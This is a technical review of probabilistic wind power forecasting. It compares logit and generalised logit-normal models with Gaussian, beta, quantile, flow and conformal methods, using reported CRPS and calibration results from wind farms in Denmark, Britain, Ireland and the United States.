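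In the simulation, the online method closed almost 90% of the gap between the fixed-limit model and the true distribution. It needed about 500 readings to find b and 2,000 to find ν, then followed both closely. Recursive maximum likelihood followed a falling limit but not a rising one. A likely reason is that its upward steps are tiny, because readings just below b have very steep gradients, which make R large, while a reading above b has a gradient of only about 0.5.

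The simulation somewhat favoured the new methods because the data came from the model they fit, σ² started at its correct value, and Pierrot and Pinson chose the settings after looking at the first simulated series.

At Anholt, the online method's CRPS was 34% lower than persistence's and 18% lower than the fixed-limit model's. Refitting every 500 readings did worse than persistence. Its estimates jumped from one fit to the next, and its limits were mostly above 1. Recursive maximum likelihood kept b close to 1 and improved the forecasts little. Only the online method found periods with a limit clearly below 1. Pierrot and Pinson compared these periods with the power series and thought they looked plausible. Comparing them with records of the operator's orders and turbine outages would be a stronger test.

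The online method's intervals were too narrow, so too many outcomes fell in the extreme tails of its distributions. The CRPS was still low because these outcomes were usually not far outside the intervals. Recalibration with past PIT values could widen the intervals only up to b, because the forecast contains no values above it.

The gain also required an aggressive setting. Cross-validation chose η = 0.03 and m = 1, so each step used a single reading. With m = 5, the limit moved more slowly and stayed closer to 1, and the CRPS was similar to that of the recursive methods. But Hazan and colleagues had shown that the method may diverge if m is too small, and it did diverge in the simulation with m = 1.

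It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement comes from real changes in the farm's limit. With such fast updates, b can drop to just above the current output whenever the wind is steady, which narrows the next forecast whether or not a restriction exists. When the wind then picks up, the outcome lies above b. This would produce both the low CRPS and the narrow intervals. The comparison also changed both the estimation method and the treatment of b. Running online normalised gradient descent with b fixed at 1 would separate their effects, but Pierrot and Pinson did not include that model.

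Pierrot proposes another approach, which includes uncertainty about the limit in the forecast. The limit can take any of several values between 0 and 1, each with its own probability, and the predictive distribution is a weighted average of generalised logit-normal distributions with these limits. An output above one candidate limit still has a positive probability if there is a higher candidate. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternately estimates the probabilities of the candidate limits and the model's other parameters. This worked on simulated data when the model was fitted to a whole series at once, but the version that updates with each reading needs more work before Pierrot can apply it to a real wind farm.

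## What tests on wind farms have found

Researchers have tested logit models with a fixed upper limit on output from Denmark, Ireland, Britain and the United States. Their tests differ in time step, in the choice of ν and in the model on the raw scale that served for comparison:

| Study | Output | Time step | Horizon | ν | Best raw-scale comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierrot and Pinson | Anholt | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.37, or updated | Gaussian AR |
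| Pinson | Horns Rev | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.2 | censored Gaussian AR |
| Shen and colleagues | 101 British farms, one by one | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | between 0.1 and 3 | persistence |
| Lau and McSharry | 64 Irish farms, added up | 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 24 hours | 1 | truncated normal with exponential smoothing |
| Mauch and colleagues | Texas and Midwest grids | 1 hour | 1 hour and 1 day | 1 | none |

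A transformed model can outperform its benchmark for reasons unrelated to the transformation. For example, it may be the only one of the two that adapts to new data or keeps its forecasts within the bounds.

### Separating the transformation from adaptation

The Anholt test is the only one that varies the transformation and adaptation separately. Pierrot and Pinson fitted a Gaussian AR model to x and another to the generalised logit of x, each with two past values. They estimated each model once on data from July 2013 to March 2014, and also in an adaptive version that updates its parameters after every reading. The average CRPS from April to August 2014, in per cent of capacity, was:

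| | Fixed | Adaptive | Change from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for x | 1.28 | 1.23 | −4% |
| Gaussian for y | 1.21 | 1.06 | −12% |
| Change from transforming | −5% | −14% | |

Persistence, spread out by its 20 latest errors, scored 1.36%.

The two changes help more together than separately. Transforming alone lowers the CRPS by 0.07% of capacity and adapting alone by 0.05%, but doing both lowers it by 0.22%, almost twice their sum. This is probably because the running estimate of σ² lags behind the level of output on the raw scale, while on the transformed scale it can follow slower changes in the weather.

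The adaptive logit model has a parameter, ν, that the Gaussian model lacks, and it updates ν. Both differences may also have contributed. An adaptive logit model with ν fixed at 1.37 would show how much updating ν matters, but Pierrot and Pinson did not run one.

The Gaussian forecasts were also plain normal distributions, so they gave some probability to values below 0 and above 1. On average, this worsens the CRPS only slightly unless the farm's output is very close to a bound. The fixed Gaussian model had a typical error of 2.8% of capacity. If such a forecast is centred on zero, censoring it by moving the half of its probability below zero onto the bound improves the CRPS by 0.33% of capacity, whatever the outcome. If it is centred one standard deviation above zero, the improvement is only 0.02%. A farm that stood still for a fifth of the time would gain about 0.07% of capacity from censoring,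 as much as the fixed model gained from the transformation. Anholt probably stands still much less often, but censoring could account for part of the 5%.

The transformation had a much smaller effect on point forecasts:

| Root mean square error, % of capacity | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for x | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| Gaussian for y | 2.74 | 2.70 |

Persistence had an error of 3.27%. Adaptation matters more than the transformation here, since the adaptive Gaussian model outperforms the fixed logit model. Ten minutes ahead, Gaussian and logit forecasts have nearly the same centre. The transformation mainly changes their width and shape, which the root mean square error does not measure.

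All the test months fell in spring and summer, so the figures could differ in a winter with more hours near full output. Letting the upper limit move as well lowered the CRPS at Anholt to 0.89%, but there are doubts, discussed in the previous section, about what the moving limit was following.

### A censored benchmark at Horns Rev

Pinson compared AR models at Horns Rev that all used three past values, choosing their settings on data from February to May 2005 and testing them on 29,683 ten-minute readings from June 2005 to January 2006. The average CRPS fell from 2.01% of capacity with the Gaussian benchmark to 1.86% with the generalised logit, a reduction of 7.5%, and to 1.80% when the weights and σ² could also depend on wind direction. The Gaussian benchmark was both adaptive and censored, so neither adaptation nor probability placed on impossible values can explain why its CRPS was higher.

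The monthly figures are less even:

| CRPS, % of capacity | Gaussian | Generalised logit | With wind direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| July | 2.01 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| August | 1.99 | 1.86 | 1.82 |
| September | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| October | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| November | 2.31 | 1.93 | 1.94 |
| December | 2.23 | 1.92 | 1.88 |
| January | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.79 |

The generalised logit did better than the Gaussian model in seven of the eight months. It was 16% better in November and 14% better in December, but 3% worse in January. Its point forecasts were still better in January, with a mean absolute error of 2.40% of capacity against 2.45%, so the problem must have been the width or shape of its distributions.

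Adding wind direction corrected most of this fault. Almost half of the total improvement over the eight months came in January. Pinson found that σ² was highest for westerly and north-westerly winds, which arrive from the North Sea. A single σ² averages over the last few weeks of weather, so it can be far off after the wind turns. This may be what happened in January, though Pinson does not discuss that month.

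The spread between months also gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the overall gain. The monthly difference between the Gaussian and the generalised logit model averages 0.155% of capacity. Treating the eight months as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.27% of capacity, or 2 to 14% of the benchmark's score. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain even for this one farm.

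As at Anholt, the point forecasts improved less than the distributions. The transformation reduced the mean absolute error from 2.45% to 2.38% of capacity and the root mean square error from 4.54% to 4.50%. The logit model was better than simple persistence in every month, while the Gaussian AR model had a higher mean absolute error than persistence in November and December.

In the journal version, Pinson reports that the generalised logit-normal distribution also beat the beta distribution at Horns Rev.

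### From one farm to a hundred

Anholt and Horns Rev are large offshore farms in Denmark. Shen and colleagues tested the method on half-hourly data from 101 British farms. They trained each model on one calendar year and tested it on the next. They did this three times per farm, for 303 tests in total. Each AR model used from one to six past values, and they chose the number for each model.

| Average CRPS, % of capacity | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
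|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 3.793 | 4.108 | 3.815 |
| Logit, fixed | 3.684 | 3.987 | 3.676 |
| Generalised logit, fixed | 3.671 | 3.976 | 3.664 |
| Generalised logit, recursive least squares | 3.676 | 3.996 | 3.667 |
| Generalised logit, recursive maximum likelihood | 3.701 | 4.001 | 3.694 |
| Generalised logit, Bayesian, ν constant | 3.656 | 3.977 | 3.655 |
| Generalised logit, Bayesian, ν updated | 3.651 | 3.975 | 3.644 |

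The table has no AR model for x, so it does not measure the gain from the transformation alone. Persistence is the only method on the raw scale, and the logit models differ from it in both the transformation and the AR weights. Averaged over the farms, the ordinary logit improved on persistence by 3.0 to 3.8%, depending on the year, and the generalised logit by 3.3 to 4.1%.

These figures suggest a limit on how much the transformation can improve the CRPS. Persistence here means a censored Gaussian with constant variance, centred on the latest value. An AR model for x with the same kind of distribution includes persistence as a special case, so after a year of training it should usually do at least as well. If it does, the transformation can account for at most 3 to 4% of the CRPS on average, compared with 5% for the fixed models at Anholt and 7.5% at Horns Rev. This limit is not certain,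 because least squares does not minimise the CRPS and an AR model can do worse than persistence for a month or two, as happened at Horns Rev. Running the untested AR model for x on the same data would be an easy way to settle the question.

The longer time step may explain part of the difference, since the logit should fit best over the shortest horizons. The typical British farm may also differ from the two Danish ones in other ways.

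Improvements over persistence are hard to compare across studies because persistence gives a single value, and someone has to choose a spread to turn it into a distribution. At Anholt the spread was based on the last 20 errors, so it changed constantly. In Britain it was the same all year, which should make persistence easier to beat. Yet the best model beat persistence by 22% at Anholt and by less than 5% in Britain.

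Adaptation also helped much less in Britain. Recursive maximum likelihood, which gave the 1.06% at Anholt, had a higher average CRPS than the fixed model in all three years. It ranked first of the seven methods in 91 of the 303 tests but sixth or seventh in 126, so a test on a single farm could have made it look like one of the best methods or one of the worst. Shen and colleagues attributed the failures to numerical instability.

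The Bayesian method with an updated ν ranked first most often, in 129 tests, but it ranked sixth or seventh in 40. The Bayesian method with a constant ν was more dependable. It ranked first in only 34 tests, but sixth in just five and never last. Persistence ranked last in 238 tests and first in 13. The Bayesian method with an updated ν had the lowest average CRPS in every year, but its score was only about 0.5% below the fixed generalised logit's in 2021 and 2023, and practically the same in 2022.

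Adaptation helped more when the comparison included the 27 farms with unstable apparent capacity. For 2022, including them increased the Bayesian method's lead over the fixed model, measured as improvement over persistence, from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. An adaptive model is clearly suited to a newly built farm that is still connecting turbines.

### Is ν worth estimating?

The British data allow a direct comparison of the ordinary and generalised logit, since the two fixed models are otherwise alike. Estimating ν lowered the average CRPS by about 0.3% in each of the three years. This gain was tiny, at 0.012% of capacity, or 12 kilowatts for a 100-megawatt farm. Updating ν within the Bayesian method lowered the CRPS by a further 0.05 to 0.3%.

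An average over many farms can hide larger gains at a few of them, particularly where ν is far from 1. The reported values are:

| Output | ν | Method | Output with the largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horns Rev | 3.2 | cross-validation | 0.64 |
| Anholt, settings for point forecasts | 1.39 | maximum likelihood | 0.53 |
| Anholt, settings for distributions | 1.37 | maximum likelihood | 0.53 |
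| British farms | near 1 for a large share | joint fit, limited to 0.1 to 3 | 0.50 if ν = 1 |
| Ireland, Texas, Midwest | 1 | assumed | 0.50 |

Horns Rev stands out, but this may be due as much to the fitting method as to the farm. Pinson chose the ν with the lowest CRPS, using an estimate of σ² that gives little weight to errors near the bounds, whereas maximum likelihood gives full weight to every reading, including those near zero, where ν matters most. The clipping thresholds also differed. Until both farms are fitted in the same way, the gap between 3.2 and 1.4 is weak evidence of a difference in their turbines or wind.

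In the months Pinson used to choose the settings, the CRPS drops markedly as ν rises above 1. But the test months included no model with ν = 1, which is the ordinary logit, so neither Danish study measures on new data how much of the gain comes from the shape parameter and how much from the ordinary logit.

In the disturbance test at one British farm, described in the previous section, Shen and colleagues found that disturbing σ² or ν improved the forecasts about as often as it worsened them. The values fitted to the training year were therefore not the best ones for the following year. They conclude that ν changes over time and that forecasters should use adaptive methods.

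The same result would appear if ν hardly affected the score. The best value in any one year would then be largely a matter of chance, and a random change would be as likely to move ν away from the next year's best value as towards it. In the Bayesian method, disturbing ν had almost no effect on the score. Shen and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the method corrects ν, but a score that barely depends on ν would explain it equally well. In their plots of two two-week periods at one farm, ν drifted gently with no obvious relation to output.

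A forecaster with one farm and little time can therefore start with the ordinary logit. Estimating ν is easier to justify at a farm where past errors are clearly larger near full output than near zero.

### Hours ahead in Ireland

The Irish results for the combined output of many farms do not show the transformation doing worse over longer horizons. This might be expected because the uncertainty near the bounds no longer shrinks as the logit implies. Lau and McSharry fitted their models to about four months of quarter-hourly data starting in July 2007 and tested them on the next two months, up to 1 January 2008.

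They compared two logit models with two models for x. The logit models forecast the changes in y, one with a constant variance and one with a variance that rises after large errors (a GARCH model). The models for x use exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values that gives older values less weight, and add a correction for the latest error. The forecasts from these models for x are truncated normal distributions, again with either a constant or a changing variance.

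| CRPS, % of capacity | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, truncated normal | 1.9 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| Truncated normal, constant variance | 1.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 12.9 |
| Truncated normal, changing variance | 1.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| Logit, constant variance | 1.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Logit, changing variance | 1.6 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 12.0 |

A logit model had the lowest CRPS at every horizon. With constant variance, the logit's advantage was 4% at 6 hours and 8% at both 12 and 24 hours. With changing variance, it was 9% at 6 hours, 1% at 12 hours and 3% at 24 hours.

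Letting the variance change helped the truncated normal model at 12 and 24 hours but hardly affected the logit model. This would make sense if much of the change in variance on the raw scale comes from changes in the level of output, which the logit already accounts for.

The logit model also gave better point forecasts, which suggests that its advantage did not come only from the shape of its distribution. With constant variance, its root mean square error was 6% lower than the truncated normal model's at six hours, 8% lower at 12 and 10% lower at 24, so the centre of the forecast improved about as much as the whole distribution. This may be partly because the logit model used two past changes and three past errors instead of one of each. The back-transformation may also have contributed, because it moves the mean of x towards the middle of its range as the horizon grows. Truncation does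 this too, but to a different extent.

Persistence forecasts allow a cleaner comparison because they are centred on the latest value on either scale. Lau and McSharry tested them on both scales, and the truncated normal version scored better than the logit version. They estimated the truncated normal's variance from the previous 12 hours, so it could follow the level of output without a transformation. This is evidence that a raw-scale model with a well-chosen variance can match a logit model, at least for a total that stays away from full output.

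The ranking also depended on how much data was used for fitting. When Lau and McSharry fitted the models to only 40% of the series, about ten weeks, the truncated normal model with changing variance beat the logit models.

The two-month test period contains only 57 separate days, so a difference of 1% or even 3% between day-ahead forecasts could easily be due to chance. The season also changed between the first four months and the test months. A constant truncated normal forecast, with its mean and variance taken from the first four months, scored 15.9%, while a constant forecast using the actual distribution of output in those months scored 17.5%. This is probably because truncation raised the mean of the truncated normal forecast and the test months were windier.

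### A day ahead in Texas and the Midwest

Mauch and colleagues applied the logit to both the forecast and the outcome. They took day-ahead forecasts that grid operators had already made from weather models, and treated the logit of the forecast, here q, and the logit of the outcome, y, as jointly normal. Five parameters describe the whole model: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. For a given forecast, y is then normal with a mean that is linear in q and a standard deviation that is the same at every level. Their estimates imply:

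Texas: mean of y = −0.81 + 0.88(q + 0.74), standard deviation 1.02

Midwest: mean of y = −0.89 + 1.03(q + 0.82), standard deviation 0.46

Mapping the quantiles back gives the following medians and 95% intervals for output:

| Forecast | Texas | Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.32) | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| 0.50 | 0.46 (0.10 to 0.86) | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| 0.80 | 0.74 (0.28 to 0.96) | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.91) |

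The Texas column reproduces the skewness and the bias in the data. The slope of 0.88 pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, and the long upper tail at low output raises the mean outcome to about 0.09 when the forecast is 0.05. The conclusion of the working paper reverses the direction of the bias shown in its own data. The variance of y is 1.04 in Texas and 0.21 in the Midwest, well below 2, the limit above which a second peak can appear. With a weather forecast, the distribution therefore still has a single peak a day ahead, whereas a random walk fitted to ten-minute changes would have produced two peaks long before then.

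Mauch and colleagues checked these intervals leniently. They compared them with intervals computed directly from the outcomes for forecasts within a moving window 0.1 wide, and judged the agreement reasonably close. They used the same data to fit and check the model, calculated no score, and tested no other method. In the Midwest they could not check the intervals for high forecasts, because output hardly ever exceeded 0.8. The transformed output there was also skewed to the left. They attribute this to orders to reduce output, which their Midwest data were not corrected for.

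The joint normal model's main advantage is that it needs only five parameters, whereas fitting a separate beta distribution in each of 50 forecast ranges takes 100. It also has no jumps between ranges. Mauch and colleagues found similar agreement when they replaced the day-ahead forecasts with one-hour persistence forecasts.

### Why the forecasts are often still too wide

The forecasts with lower CRPS were not always well calibrated. At Horns Rev, the Gaussian forecasts were clearly too wide, while the logit forecasts were close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. At Anholt, the adaptive logit model was the best calibrated. In Ireland, the logit forecasts for the next 15 minutes were too wide and the truncated normal ones too narrow, and the truncated normal model with changing variance came closest to good calibration overall. In Britain, the forecasts from all seven methods tended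 to be too wide.

Shen and colleagues drew a reliability curve for every British farm and plotted the median curve with a band containing the middle half of the curves. The median was S-shaped for every method, though slightly less so for the two Bayesian ones. Calibration varied more from farm to farm for recursive least squares and recursive maximum likelihood, whose bands were wider than those of the Bayesian methods.

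The transformation worked as intended at the farm that Shen and colleagues plotted. The interval containing the middle half of the forecast distribution was usually less than 0.1 wide when output was below 0.2 or above 0.8, and up to 0.2 wide in between. The remaining error must come from something other than the level of output.

Changes in the weather are a likely cause. Suppose the errors of y are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 in steady weather, which prevails 80% of the time, and 0.6 in gusty weather. A model with a single σ would estimate it as 0.32. Its 50% interval would contain 63% of outcomes, and its 90% interval 92%. On average, the forecasts would look too wide, mostly in the middle of the distribution. In gusty weather, however, the 90% interval would contain only 62% of outcomes.

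The Irish test supports this explanation. In the 10% of the test period with the most variable output, the logit model with changing variance was better calibrated than the one with constant variance, even though their average CRPS was almost the same. A grid operator who sets reserves for gusty days would have good reason to prefer the model with changing variance.

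## Other ways to keep a forecast within its bounds

A forecaster can let the variance change with the level of output without transforming the series, for example by modelling x as a Gaussian that is cut off at 0 and 1 and whose standard deviation depends on that level. Other methods start from a distribution confined to the range from 0 to 1, forecast the wind instead of the power, or let the data determine the shape of the forecast.

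### Gaussians with a changing variance

Tastu and colleagues built such a forecast for Nysted. They used an existing system's point forecast as the centre μ and estimated the variance by modelling that system's squared errors, with coefficients that could vary smoothly with other variables and adapt to new data. They then used censoring to move the probability outside the range onto the bounds. Models that switch between weather regimes did not improve the forecasts.

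Most of the CRPS improvement from a logit transformation comes from getting the spread right, which a Gaussian with the right variance also does. For the logistic power curve used earlier, with a wind-speed error of 1 metre per second and a median forecast of 5% of capacity, the true distribution is logit-normal. A censored Gaussian with the true mean and standard deviation has an expected CRPS only 0.06% of capacity worse than that of the true distribution. With the standard deviation of 0.12 fitted to all levels at once, the loss is about 0.8% of capacity.

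The shape matters more in the tails. In the same example, output has a 2.1% chance of exceeding 17% of capacity, but the Gaussian with the right variance puts this chance at only 0.3%. The Gaussian also gives a 6% chance of a standstill, which practically never happens on this curve. A grid operator who plans for rare events would notice these errors, although they hardly affect the CRPS.

Direct comparisons give conflicting results. At Horns Rev, the generalised logit-normal distribution beat a censored normal for forecasts ten minutes ahead. At Nysted, Tastu and colleagues compared the censored normal, generalised logit-normal and beta distributions from 15 minutes to eight hours ahead, and the censored normal did best. The censored normal at Horns Rev had the same variance at all levels of output, while the one at Nysted had its own variance model. The horizons at Nysted were also longer,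 so the spread near the bounds probably shrank less than the logit implies. In Lau and McSharry's persistence forecasts for Ireland, the truncated normal version also beat the logit version.

### Beta distributions

A beta distribution needs no cutting off. Its two parameters can be written as a mean m and a precision κ, with a = mκ and b = (1 − m)κ in the density given earlier. The variance is

m(1 − m)/(1 + κ)

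With a constant κ, the standard deviation is therefore proportional to √(m(1 − m)), the pattern that the arcsine transformation stabilises. For κ = 8, the standard deviation is 0.167 at half output and 0.073 at 5% of capacity. On the logistic curve with small wind errors, the value at 5% would be 0.032, and κ would have to rise to about 45 there to match it.

A beta distribution with constant precision is thus at a disadvantage for forecasts a few minutes ahead. This may partly explain why Pinson found in the 2012 article that the generalised logit-normal distribution gave better point and probabilistic forecasts than the beta at Horns Rev. The beta looks more suitable for forecasts a day or two ahead, because their spread shrinks less towards the bounds.

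The beta distribution can also put a lot of probability very close to a bound. With m = 0.05 and κ = 8, a is 0.4, and 16% of the probability lies below 0.1% of capacity. But the probability of exactly zero is 0, so data with standstills require either clipping or an "inflated" beta distribution, which has separate point masses at the bounds.

Beta regression lets the mean depend on other variables, usually through a logit:

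ln(m/(1 − m)) = θ₀ + θ₁w

where w might be the forecast wind speed. Here the logit applies to the mean of x, whereas a logit-normal model describes the mean of the logit of x. The mean forecast therefore comes directly from the inverse logit, without the correction for bias that a back-transformed forecast needs. Capelletti, Raimondo and De Nicolao, in *Wind power curve modeling*, use beta regression to turn the power curve into a distribution of power for each wind speed.

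A beta model is less convenient to estimate than a Gaussian AR model. There is no formula for the best coefficients, so software has to search for them numerically, and recursive least squares does not apply. A beta model also generally requires simulation to produce a forecast distribution several steps ahead, while a Gaussian AR model has a formula for it.

### Undoing the power curve

A forecaster who knows the turbine's power curve can invert it. In *Improved Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts with an Inverse Power Curve Transformation* (2013), Messner, Zeileis and colleagues convert each power reading into the wind speed that would produce it on the manufacturer's curve. They then regress this speed on the wind speed from a weather forecast and map the result back through the curve.

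The flat parts of the curve have no inverse, because a whole range of wind speeds gives the same output. Messner and colleagues therefore use censored regression. For a turbine like those at Klim, a standstill tells the model only that the wind was at or below 4 metres per second, and full output only that it was at or above 16. If the model forecasts a wind of 5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1.5, the probability of a standstill is

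Φ((4 − 5)/1.5) ≈ 0.25

This is the censored likelihood described earlier for zeros, with wind speed in place of y.

If the power curve is logistic, the logit also inverts it, up to a shift and a change of scale. The logit of power is then y = (w − c)/s, so the recovered wind speed is c + sy. A linear Gaussian regression gives the same power forecasts with either variable. The generalised logit inverts an asymmetric curve in the same way, but the asymmetry is estimated from the data instead of taken from the manufacturer.

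The two methods differ at the ends of the curve. With c = 10 and s = 1.5, a logit with ε = 0.001 converts zero output into an impossible wind speed of −0.4 metres per second, which least squares treats as a real observation. A cut-in speed of 4 metres per second corresponds to ε = 0.018, far above the thresholds that wind power forecasters have used. A threshold based on the cut-in speed only makes sense with a censored likelihood, because clipping at 0.018 would otherwise discard real differences between low outputs.

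Messner and colleagues tested their method on a 2-megawatt turbine in eastern Austria, with forecasts up to 48 hours ahead and 1,340 forecast-outcome pairs for each horizon. Censored linear regression on the recovered wind speeds did as well as or better than nonlinear models, including those that first converted the forecast wind into power. Converting the forecast is the more common approach, but it magnifies wind errors where the power curve is steep, which makes the errors in the regression very uneven.

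The inverse curve suits a whole farm less well, because the turbines face different winds. The farm's curve is smoother than the manufacturer's and has to be estimated. Storm shutdowns are a problem for both the logit and the inverse curve, because both map zero output to weak wind. Messner and colleagues removed periods when the turbine was off for maintenance, and a forecaster would need to treat storm shutdowns separately too.

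### Forecasting the wind first

The forecaster can instead predict wind speed as a distribution and pass every possible speed through the power curve. Every forecast then stays within the range, and the flat parts of the curve produce the probabilities of zero and full output. The method also handles storms correctly, since the curve gives zero power above the cut-off speed. Pinson and Madsen used it to convert 75 weather forecasts into power at Horns Rev. *Wind power density forecasting using ensemble predictions and time series models* also starts from the uncertainty in wind speed, for horizons of one to 10 days at five British wind farms.

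The weak point is converting wind speed to power with a single curve. This leaves out the scatter in power at a given wind speed, which was large at Klim, so the power forecasts would be too narrow even with a perfect model of the wind. Tastu and colleagues preferred to model power directly for this reason. They also pointed out that their network of farms supplied far more data than the few weather stations available.

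Di Persio and Ghadiri (2026), in *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting*, use this approach to forecast a month ahead. They model each month's wind speeds at a turbine with a Weibull distribution, a common choice with two parameters, and forecast next month's parameters from the previous 48 months. A stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous random movement, then generates ten-minute wind speeds with that distribution. A power curve fitted with boosted decision trees converts these speeds to power.

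One of their three equations is itself a transformation method. It simulates a Gaussian series z that reverts to its mean and maps it to wind speed by

w = L · (−ln(1 − Φ(z)))^(1/k)

where L and k are the scale and shape of the Weibull distribution. Together with the power curve, this gives a map from a Gaussian variable to power, as the inverse logit does. Unlike the inverse logit, it reaches exact zeros and full output.

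Di Persio and Ghadiri tested the method on one turbine at Kelmarsh in England for January 2021. The three equations had almost the same CRPS for wind speed, between 1.569 and 1.575 metres per second, but one ran about seven times faster than the transformed Gaussian. A correct normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2.8 metres per second would have a similar score, so the forecast describes how windy the month will be, not when the wind will blow. For power, the simulated and observed distributions were 26 to 28 kilowatts apart, or less than 1.4% of capacity, but the forecast of total energy was 7.3% too low. One month at one turbine is too little data to tell whether this is typical, and the test included no logit-type model.

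### Quantiles, kernels and trees

All the methods so far fix the family of distributions for power or wind in advance. Pinson calls such forecasts parametric and contrasts them with nonparametric ones, which usually consist of a set of quantiles.

Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately. For the τ quantile q, it minimises the average of

τ(x − q) if x ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if x < q

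For τ = 0.25, this is a quarter of the loss of the trader described earlier. Quantiles estimated separately can cross, so that, for example, the 30% quantile is below the 25% quantile. Forecasters usually fix this by sorting the estimates.

A linear quantile model can also predict quantiles outside the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the model to the logit-transformed series y prevents this, because the inverse logit maps the quantiles of y to quantiles of x between 0 and 1. This does not require a normal distribution. The logit also makes the spread more even, so fewer coefficients may be enough to describe how the spacing between quantiles changes.

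Kernel methods place a small curve around each past outcome that occurred in similar conditions and average the curves. Near a bound, these curves extend past it. For example, a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 around an outcome of 0.01 puts 31% of its probability below zero. To prevent this, the forecaster can draw the curves on the scale of y and map the average back, which again uses the transformation without assuming normality.

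A decision tree sorts past cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the forecast wind speed exceeds 9 metres per second. Gradient boosting adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees can learn the power curve, the effect of wind direction and how the two interact without a formula for any of them.

An adaptive quantile regression performed best overall at Nysted, but Tastu and colleagues attributed most of the improvement over local forecasts to correcting the point forecasts with data from other farms.

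Nonparametric models need more data because they don't assume a shape for the distribution. Messner and colleagues warn that these models have many parameters, so their estimates can be unstable when data are scarce. Extreme quantiles are the hardest to estimate, since only about one outcome in a hundred falls below the 1% quantile, and those outcomes come from only a few spells of weather. Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, therefore estimated only the 5% to 95% quantiles for their nonparametric benchmarks and attached a parametric distribution at each end.

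### Learning the transformation

A normalising flow replaces the fixed transformation by one learned from data. It looks for an increasing function g that turns x into a standard normal variable, and maximises the likelihood with the density

f(x) = φ(g(x)) · g′(x)

The last factor is the Jacobian term. The generalised logit-normal distribution already has this form, with

g(x) = (ln(x^ν/(1 − x^ν)) − μ)/σ

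A flow usually builds g from a sequence of simple steps whose parameters can depend on inputs such as the weather forecast. Its forecast distribution can therefore have two peaks in one situation and a long tail in another, whereas a logit model can only change μ and σ.

Exact zeros cause the same problem as before, or a worse one. If a series contains many zeros and g can become arbitrarily steep there, the density at zero grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. The flow could then reach a very high likelihood by fitting only the zeros. However flexible the transformation is, the zeros still need censoring or a separate point mass.

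Diffusion models also turn noise into data, but in many small steps. During training, the procedure adds noise to real outcomes until only noise remains, and a model learns to reverse each step. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) used boosted trees to learn the reverse steps and drew 50 samples for each forecast. Fifty samples give a rough idea of the 5% quantile and very little information about the 1% quantile.

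### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction starts from any model and adjusts its intervals until they reach a target coverage on data that the model has not seen. Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2026), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, a study first posted in 2025, apply it to logit-normal and beta regression. The simpler version for a logit-normal model with constant variance works as follows:

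1. Fit the model for y to one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute errors of y on the other part.
3. For 90% intervals and 99 such errors, take the 90th smallest and call it q.
4. Map the ends of the interval from μ − q to μ + q back to the scale of x.

One recommendation for beta regression is to replace the absolute error with |Φ⁻¹(F(x))|, which measures on a normal scale how far the PIT value is from the centre of the forecast. The resulting intervals stay between 0 and 1 and are skewed in the right direction.

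This "split" version uses only part of the data for fitting. The "full" version uses all of it, but refits the model for every candidate value of the new outcome. Wu and colleagues simulated data from both kinds of model. For 90% intervals from the full version, coverage and average width were:

| Source of the data | Sample size | Logit-normal model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 50 | 90.4%, 0.460 | 90.5%, 0.458 |
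| Logit-normal | 1,000 | 91.3%, 0.438 | 91.0%, 0.435 |
| Beta | 50 | 90.9%, 0.501 | 90.8%, 0.492 |
| Beta | 1,000 | 91.4%, 0.477 | 91.8%, 0.469 |

Choosing the wrong model barely changed coverage and changed the interval width by at most 2%. With 50 cases, the split version gave wider intervals, with a width of 0.511 for the logit-normal model on its own data, and their coverage was 92.4%.

They also predicted the body fat percentage of young women from measurements such as waist and hip size. The beta intervals were about 7% narrower than the logit-normal ones (0.129 against 0.139). Both contained 95% of the outcomes, but the test set had only 20 women, so each method missed one. All the values lay between 0.07 and 0.39, so this is a mild test of behaviour near a bound.

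The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Wind power readings are not exchangeable, because calm hours tend to follow calm hours and one winter differs from the next. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases, so coverage that is too high at one power level can offset coverage that is too low at another. At the farm that spends half its time at 5% of capacity and half at 50%, intervals built on the raw scale extend 0.21 on either side of the forecast. They contain practically every outcome at the low level but only 80% at the high one.

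A logit transformation corrects this imbalance if it makes the errors equally large at both levels. After mapping back through the logistic function, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14 at the low level and from 0.25 to 0.75 at the high one, with 90% coverage at each. The conformal step corrects the overall width, and the transformation determines how the width varies with the level.

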